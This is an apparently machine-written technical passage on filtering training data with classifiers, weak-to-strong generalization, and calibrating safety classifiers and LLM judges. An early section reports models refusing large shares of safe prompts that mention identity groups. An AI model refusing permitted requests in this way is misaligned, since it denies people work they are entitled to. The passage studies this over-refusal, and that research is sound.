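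Human raters agreed that filtering reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification they disagreed with most of the remaining high toxicity scores. This is the base-rate problem again. If a classifier catches 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, two thirds of its flags are correct when 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, but only 15% are correct when 1% are toxic. Once a model rarely writes toxic text, most of the remaining flags are mistakes, and further training against the scores mainly teaches the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier scores as toxic. After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the continuations with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

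Biased scores can also distort comparisons between dialects. After the strictest filtering, the classifier scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap, and their average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 are too close to tell apart with 100 samples each.

Average prediction quality is a poor way to check for such bias. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that reject bad outputs as a model writes. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of all outputs, the model's loss per token on a document with n tokens can rise by at most

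−ln(ε) / n

For a filter that accepts as little as 1% of outputs, the increase on a 100-token document is at most 0.046. An increase that small would hardly show up in an average, even if the filter rejected every text that mentions a female actor.

Both studies used small models and scorers that are now old, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the bias is today. The Helpful and Harmless audit found a related effect in 2024. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke bad answers, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part.

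To test this explanation, Chehbouni's team removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, about 4% of the data.

| Model | Safe requests refused: all data | Safe requests refused: terms removed | Unsafe requests refused: all data | Unsafe requests refused: terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
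| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |

Needless refusals fell in two of the three models, and in GPT-2 they fell for almost every identity term. But all three models also refused fewer unsafe requests, and in GPT-2 that drop was larger than the drop in needless refusals. The researchers don't recommend the smaller dataset as a remedy. Better labels for the same examples might preserve more of the refusals of unsafe requests.

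### Labelling tokens instead of documents

A document-level filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if only one paragraph is the problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

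They created the labels in three steps.

1. They took the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Google's Gemma 2 9B and had language models describe each one. About 600 features concerned medicine.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, at four standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some activity on at least one of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed. In a phrase like "insert the catheter", the label can thus spread from the last word to the first two.
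3. They trained a much cheaper classifier with 224 million parameters on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text on both sides of a token, so it can tell a computer virus from a biological one. Its F1 was 0.89 on held-out web text.

The researchers filtered FineWeb-Edu with this classifier and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the filter let the model read medical tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The other also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

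The effect grew with scale. With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models with token filtering did no better than guessing on two medical exams, while their results outside biomedicine hardly changed. Restoring the knowledge by further training took 13 times as much text as it did with RMU, a method that removes knowledge after pretraining.

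Filtering also affected how well the models learned to refuse. When the researchers later trained them to refuse medical questions, the model trained with placeholders did so twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

To measure the cost of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped the classifier's labels. The original classifier was wrong on 11% of tokens, so flipping a share r of the labels gives an error rate of

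(1 − 2r) × 0.11 + r

This is the same formula as for random flips in general. With r = 0.1, the error rate rises to 19%. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less. Random errors are therefore harmful here, even though they preserve the classifier's ranking, because the model still learns from each medical token that gets through the filter.

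Rathi and Radford's remedy is to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Suppose that, in the example at the start, a lower threshold raised recall from 90% to 99% and false alarms from 5% to 30%. The harmful texts left in the corpus would fall from 100 to 10, while the harmless texts would fall only from 94,050 to 69,300. A large enough model can learn what it needs from the remaining harmless text. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave better trade-offs as the models grew, but they worsened predictions on all kinds of text.

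Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to harmful text. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, which makes it easier to recognise than deceit or polite cruelty. The added errors were also random, whereas a real classifier may consistently misjudge certain kinds of text. If it gave polite threats a score of almost zero, lowering the threshold would remove a great deal of harmless text before it removed any of the threats.

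### When a student does better than its teacher

A student model doesn't have to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

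The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on true labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The term works somewhat like the sharpened targets in self-training, because it lets the student's own prediction outweigh a doubtful label.

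The researchers' explanation is that the strong model already understands the task from pretraining, and mainly learns from the labels which of its concepts to use. If so, it might avoid some of its teacher's blind spots. For example, if it already groups polite threats with blunt ones, labels for the blunt ones might teach it to recognise both, even if its teacher labelled the polite ones harmless.

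However, the same method did particularly badly on reward modelling for ChatGPT, the task closest to judging the safety of answers. Burns and colleagues also converted the language tasks to yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer, so their results don't cover a harm that appears in 1% of texts. They note that a weak model's errors are much harder to overcome than uniform random noise, because the errors depend on the content of the example. A student model that is good at predicting people might also learn to imitate human labellers' mistakes, whereas the models in this study had less reason to become good at imitating a small model's errors.

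Later theory gives some conditions for success. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, and the student shouldn't train for too long, since it would eventually fit the teacher's errors. For predicting a score instead of a class, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

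If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A developer can measure the disagreement without any true labels, but if the assumptions fail, they can't use it to tell whether the teacher or the student is right.

Rathi and Radford tested the idea on filters themselves by training weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model and using their labels to train classifiers on top of a 224-million-parameter model. The token-level students were more accurate than their teachers, but the document-level students were consistently worse.

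The number of labels may explain part of this difference. A token-level classifier is trained on the same word in many contexts, so its teacher's scattered mistakes can average out, whereas each document supplies only one label. Token-level classifiers also worked well with coarse labels. When every token got the label that Claude Sonnet 4 had given to its whole sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those based on separate labels for each token. Most developers who score a corpus still use one score per document, the case in which the student failed to improve on its teacher.

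## What does an overconfident classifier do to the model, and can it be corrected?

A classifier can assign the right label and still give a misleading probability. Suppose 70% of the texts in some group are harmful. A classifier that gives them all 0.99 labels them as accurately as one that gives them all 0.70. The difference matters when training uses the probability itself as a soft label, a weight or a reward.

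### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort labelled texts into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its texts that are harmful. A reliability diagram plots these shares against the average scores. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated, but the points for high scores fall below the diagonal if the classifier is overconfident. Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts.

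| Score band | Texts | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each band:

ECE = sum over bands of (texts in band / all texts) × |share harmful − average score|

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.098, or 9.8%. Published figures usually measure confidence in the chosen label, so a score of 0.02 for harm counts as 98% confidence that the text is harmless.

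ECE is an average, so it can be low even when the gap in one band is large. Here the gap is 29 points among the texts that a developer would penalise most. A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE. If a classifier gave every text 0.272, the overall share of harmful texts, its ECE would be zero, although it couldn't tell any two texts apart. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging the squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Lower is better, and the classifier in the table gets about 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the useless one.

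### Why networks become overconfident

Ordinary training can make a classifier overconfident, as can counting copied rules twice or sharpening pseudo-labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an early five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

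They attribute the overconfidence to the loss, which for a correct prediction falls from 0.105 at 0.9 confidence to 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further only by making the network more confident. On new examples, some of those confident predictions are wrong, and a wrong prediction at 0.99 has a loss of 4.6. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting its probabilities, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have kept training.

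Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in those with a weaker penalty on large parameters. They don't claim to have shown that these features cause overconfidence.

### How overconfident language models are as judges

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models chose between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one in each of 350 pairs, and stated their confidence. The table shows some of the results.

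| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% |

Less accurate judges were generally more overconfident. Mistral Nemo's accuracy was far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the scoring was presumably stricter than a simple choice between two answers. Measuring GPT-4o's confidence in other ways didn't help. Its ECE was 45% when confidence was based on the probabilities it assigned to the two options, and 47% when it was based on the share of ten attempts that gave the same verdict.

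The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that reports 90% for nearly everything would produce this pattern. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covered 15 models and 200 questions, the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

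Safety classifiers have the same problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The classifiers' average ECE ranged from 14% to 29% on users' requests and from 11% to 28% on models' answers. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) reported averages from 9% to 26% for 13 mostly newer classifiers in *Safety Reconstructed*.

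These figures are approximate. Both teams tested a classifier called WildGuard on ToxicChat, a public set of user requests, but one reports an ECE of 19.8% and the other 8.0%. Details such as the choice of bands or how a probability is read from the model's output can evidently change the result a great deal.

### What overconfidence does to preference training

In preference training, a model learns which of two answers, A or B, is better. Let g be the scaled preference gap. For a reward model, g is the reward of A minus the reward of B. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), g is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of A relative to B. In both cases, sigmoid(g) is the predicted probability that A is better. If the classifier's soft label for "A is better" is p, then

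loss = −p × log(sigmoid(g)) − (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(g))

The slope of this loss with respect to g is sigmoid(g) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so sigmoid(g) = p, which means

g = log(p / (1 − p))

The table gives this gap for several labels. The last column shows how much the ideal trained model would favour A over B compared with the original model, at β = 0.5. This factor is exp(g / β) for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

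| Label p | Gap g | Shift towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.3 times |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 5.4 times |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 16 times |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 81 times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 9,801 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

If a classifier gives 0.99 where 0.70 is right, the target gap is 5.4 times as large as it should be, and the labels train the model to shift towards A by a factor of 9,801 instead of 5.4. Training usually stops before the model shifts that far, but the labels keep pushing it in that direction.

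Randomly flipped labels have the opposite effect, because they shrink reward gaps. More data doesn't correct overconfidence. If people label ten similar pairs and prefer A in seven, the reward model learns a probability of about 0.7, but if a classifier labels all ten pairs 0.99, the average label is still 0.99.

Overconfidence would be easy to correct if it were uniform. If the classifier had multiplied every log-odds by 5.4, a developer could undo the effect by making β 5.4 times larger. But real overconfidence is uneven. A label of 0.99 may be right for a pair where A is clearly better, while a doubtful pair gets the same label, so the model learns both preferences equally firmly.

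This error affects other uses of the score to different degrees. A filter that removes the worst-scoring 5% of a corpus depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence that preserves the order doesn't change which texts it removes. But if a developer weights each text by one minus its score, a text with a 70% chance of being harmful that the classifier scores at 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.30.

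### Soft labels and clamping in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers encountered extreme labels in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they had a language model compare answers. It read a conversation, a principle such as "choose the less harmful response", and two answers marked (A) and (B). The researchers rescaled the probabilities it assigned to the two options so that they added up to 1. If it gave (A) 0.28 and (B) 0.12, for example, the soft label for (A) would be 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

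They made 182,831 comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a preference model, whose scores served as rewards. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. The researchers suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they also were on a separate set of test questions.

In another version, the model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually ended by naming one answer as better, so the probability of the matching letter was then close to 1. That probability measures how well the letter fits the reasoning, not how likely the reasoning is to be right. If seven of ten attempts chose A, the right soft label for A would be about 0.70, but a single attempt gives nearly 1 or nearly 0. Averaging several attempts would fix this but take several times as much compute.

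The researchers clamped the probabilities instead. Limiting them to 20–80% improved results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so the researchers used the narrower range. A label of 0.99 then becomes 0.60, and the target gap falls from 4.60 to 0.41. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

Clamping makes the labels less extreme, but it can't restore the lost differences in confidence. Since reasoning had pushed nearly all the labels to the extremes, nearly all of them must have ended up at 0.4 or 0.6, whether the case was clear or doubtful. The evidence that clamping helped is informal, since the researchers judged the responses by their impression of quality and diversity and give no figures for the different clamping ranges. Models trained with the reasoned and clamped labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than those trained with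 plain soft labels. Too much training still made models overly harsh or made them add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Does a student inherit overconfidence?

A student model trained on soft labels should inherit its teacher's overconfidence, because its loss on each kind of text is lowest when it predicts the teacher's average score. Averaging removes random variation in the scores, but not a consistent error, such as a score of 0.99 where 0.70 is right.

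Hard labels can make the student overconfident even when the teacher is not. Suppose a perfectly calibrated teacher gives each of 1,000 similar texts a 0.70 probability of being harmful. If the developer keeps only the more likely label, all 1,000 texts are labeled "harmful" and the student learns a probability of 1.

Tian and colleagues' results are only loosely consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had an ECE of 12%, while two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 line had 27% and 31%. The smaller models were also less accurate, at 60–66% compared with 77%, which alone might explain their higher ECE. A controlled test would be to train the same student twice, once on a teacher's raw scores and once on corrected ones.

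Reward training can also change the confidence that a model states in its own answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the stated confidence makes no difference to the reward, so nothing keeps it accurate. If graders prefer answers that sound sure, training favours overconfidence. A reward that includes the confidence can prevent this:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it states a confidence of 0.70, and 0.71 if it states 0.99.

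Training a model as a judge can make its calibration better or worse. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared three ordinary models with their J1 versions, which Meta had trained further as judges. On questions with a correct answer, the expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence rose from 17% to 21% for the smallest model, hardly changed for the middle one, and fell from 13% to 7% for the largest.

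### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every log-odds by a constant T, the temperature:

corrected score = sigmoid(log(p / (1 − p)) / T)

A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. To turn 0.99 into 0.70, T has to be 4.60 / 0.85, or about 5.4. Normally the developer tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest loss on labelled texts. The classifier should not have trained on these texts, because it may be nearly perfect on its own seed set, which would make its high confidence look justified.

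Guo and colleagues found that this correction reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and a document classifier's ECE on newsgroup posts from 8.0% to 4.1%. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so accuracy stays the same.

A single temperature works only if the classifier is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. The next table applies several corrections to the earlier example, treating each text as if it had its band's average score.

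| Correction | Low band | Middle band | High band | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share harmful | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.70 | |
| None | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 9.8% |
| Temperature of 5.4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 16.5% |
| Best single temperature, 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 9.3% |
| Platt scaling | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 3.7% |

The temperature that repairs the high band ruins the low one, and the best compromise barely improves the ECE. Platt scaling does better because it has an offset b as well as a slope a:

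corrected score = sigmoid(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

The table uses a = 0.40 and b = −1.01, which match the two outer bands. An offset is also the right correction for a classifier trained with extra weight on harmful examples. If the weight was 100, as for some of the SafeLM classifiers, subtracting log 100, or 4.6, from each log-odds undoes the distortion.

A developer could also replace each score with the true share in its band. This correction would be exact in the example, but it needs enough labelled texts in every band, and more flexible corrections more easily fit noise in a small sample.

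### Why a correction can fail on another corpus

Guo and colleagues' method assumes that the labelled texts and the texts to be scored come from the same source. A seed set rarely meets this condition, because developers often fill it with likely positives. If half of the seed set is harmful but only 1% of the corpus is, a score of 0.9 that was right on the seed set corresponds to a probability of about 8% in the corpus:

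new odds = old odds × new prior odds / old prior odds = 9 × 0.0101 / 1 = 0.091

This formula works only if the harmful texts in the corpus resemble those in the seed set, and likewise for the harmless ones. Usually the texts differ too. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9% on one set of requests and 68% on another. In Lek and colleagues' tests, WildGuard had an ECE of 2% on one set of answers and 24% on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

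Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how well corrections carry over from one kind of task to another. Eight small language models judged whether answers were correct in eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, summaries and code. For each judge and each pair of tasks, the researchers fitted a correction on one task and tested it on the other. The last column shows how often the correction made the Brier score worse.

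| Correction | ECE | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | – |
| Platt scaling from another task | 37.1% | 34% |
| Temperature from another task | 28.1% | 13% |
| One temperature from all other tasks | 27.1% | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 labels on the new task | 25.4% | 9% |

Platt scaling's offset makes it more accurate on one task but less reliable on the next. With four stronger judges, it did harm in 55% of cases. Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than any correction from other tasks, although the scores remained poorly calibrated. Each test used only 24 questions, so some of the remaining error is due to chance. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) develops a more elaborate way to use labels from several domains.

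Afrin and Shihab also tried adjusting for a different share of correct answers, which they estimated without labels. This adjustment, combined with Platt scaling, gave a worse average Brier score than no correction at all.

They prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new corpus without labels or further assumptions. Imagine two corpora that look identical to the classifier, where 25% of the texts are harmful in one and 75% in the other. Any method must assign the same probability in both, so it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Similar accuracy on two corpora doesn't guarantee that calibration carries over either. Suppose a judge gives half its verdicts a confidence of 0.25 and half 0.75, and these match how often the verdicts are right on the first corpus. On the second, the verdicts given 0.25 could be right 75% of the time and those given 0.75 only 25% of the time. Accuracy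 would be 50% on both corpora, but every confidence score would be off by 0.5 on the second.

In reinforcement learning, the classifier grades the model's own answers, which change during training. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 6% on answers from one language model and 39% on answers from another. A correction fitted before training may therefore not work on the answers the model gives by the end.

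### Label smoothing, ensembles and probes

Label smoothing makes the training targets less extreme. A developer who smooths by e replaces each label p with

(1 − 2e) × p + e

Label smoothing deliberately applies the formula for random flips. With e = 0.05, a label of 1 becomes 0.95, and the largest possible preference gap is 2.9. An overconfident label of 0.99 that should be 0.70 only falls to 0.94. Lowering it to 0.70 would take e = 0.30, which would also raise a correct label of 0.01 to 0.30. Smoothing limits the damage from extreme labels but doesn't identify which ones are doubtful.

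An ensemble can supply some of that information, because disagreement among its members marks a text as doubtful. Anthropic's researchers drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison and found that this made the preference model more robust. Tian and colleagues had another language model read several judges' verdicts and reasons and then decide, and they report better calibration than with simple voting. These methods don't help when all the judges are confidently wrong about the same text.

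Asking one model repeatedly is a weaker substitute. Radharapu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of ten attempts that agreed. For Llama 70B on questions with a correct answer, this gave an ECE of 21%, compared with 13% when the model stated its confidence. For Qwen 32B on human preferences, repeated asking did better, with an ECE of 8% compared with 19%.

Their remedy is a probe that uses the judge's internal activity to predict whether its verdict is correct. Training minimises the Brier score, which penalises overconfidence. For Llama 70B, the probe reduced ECE from 13% to 2.5% on new examples from the datasets used in training, and from 14.5% to 7.7% on JudgeBench, which it had not seen. On RewardBench, an easier test, it increased ECE from 4.5% to 6.7%. The judges were usually right there, so their high confidence was justified and the probe was too cautious. A learned correction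 can fail on a new corpus in the same way as temperature scaling.

Lek and colleagues changed how the classifier computes its score. Their LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe, then applies a sigmoid to the difference between the two log-probabilities. This requires the classifier to account for the whole text instead of reacting to one alarming phrase. Its average ECE of 8.8% was the lowest of the 13 classifiers, though Llama Guard 3 was close at 9.5%.

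### Leaving out doubtful labels

A developer can also abstain by leaving uncertain texts unlabelled or passing them to people. In preference training, an unlabelled pair has no effect, but a label of 0.5 pushes the gap between the two answers towards zero, which is right only if they are equally good.

Abstention works poorly against overconfidence because the most damaging errors have high scores. In the example with 1,000 texts, dropping every text scored between 0.2 and 0.8 would keep all 60 harmless texts in the top band. If a developer drops the least confident tenth instead, temperature scaling wouldn't change which texts that removes, because their order by confidence stays the same.

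Correcting the scores can lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays fixed. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted a judge's verdict only if its score was at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below that limit, so the share of accepted verdicts fell from 74% to 37%. The average loss from the decisions, as the study measured it, rose from 0.51 to 0.73. A developer who changes the scores therefore has to retest the threshold.

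### Human labels from every score band

The most dependable check is to have people label fresh texts from the corpus itself, including some from every score band. A simple random sample is inefficient because some bands are rare. If 2% of the corpus scores above 0.95, a random sample of 500 texts would include only about ten from that band. Labeling 100 texts from each of five bands takes the same effort and gives a usable estimate for each.

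A small random sample can reveal large errors. If 99% of the texts in the top band were truly harmful, the chance of finding six or more harmless ones among 20 would be about one in 30 million. More precise corrections need more labels. Even with 100 labeled texts, if 70% of the band is truly harmful, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

The low bands are worth checking too. Weighting each band in the example by its size gives an overall share of harmful texts of 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 27.2%. The lowest band contributes 4.2 of those percentage points, so an audit of flagged texts alone would miss the 15% of harmful texts that score below 0.2.

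If a developer needs only the overall share, there are cheaper methods. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate how often a judge is right about true positives (q_1) and true negatives (q_0). The corrected share is then

(flagged share + q_0 − 1) / (q_0 + q_1 − 1)

One approach uses the judge's error rates to correct the share of texts it flags. If a judge flags 20% of texts and is right 90% of the time, both on texts that should be flagged and on texts that shouldn't, the true share is 12.5%. Another approach takes the judge's average over all texts and subtracts its average error on the human-labelled ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) recommends refined versions of this second approach because their estimates vary less, especially when the judge is little better than guessing. These methods help a developer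 measure a corpus or a trained model, but they can't correct the individual labels used for training.

The scores in a band can also be right on average but wrong for every group within it. Suppose that half the texts with a score of 0.70 are in a dialect that the classifier misreads as hostile. If 50% of these texts and 90% of the others are harmful, then 70% of the band is harmful overall and its calibration error is zero. No correction based on the score alone can separate the two groups, so the developer has to sample each dialect, language or topic separately within each band. With ten groups, five bands and 20 texts for each combination, that takes 1,000 human labels.
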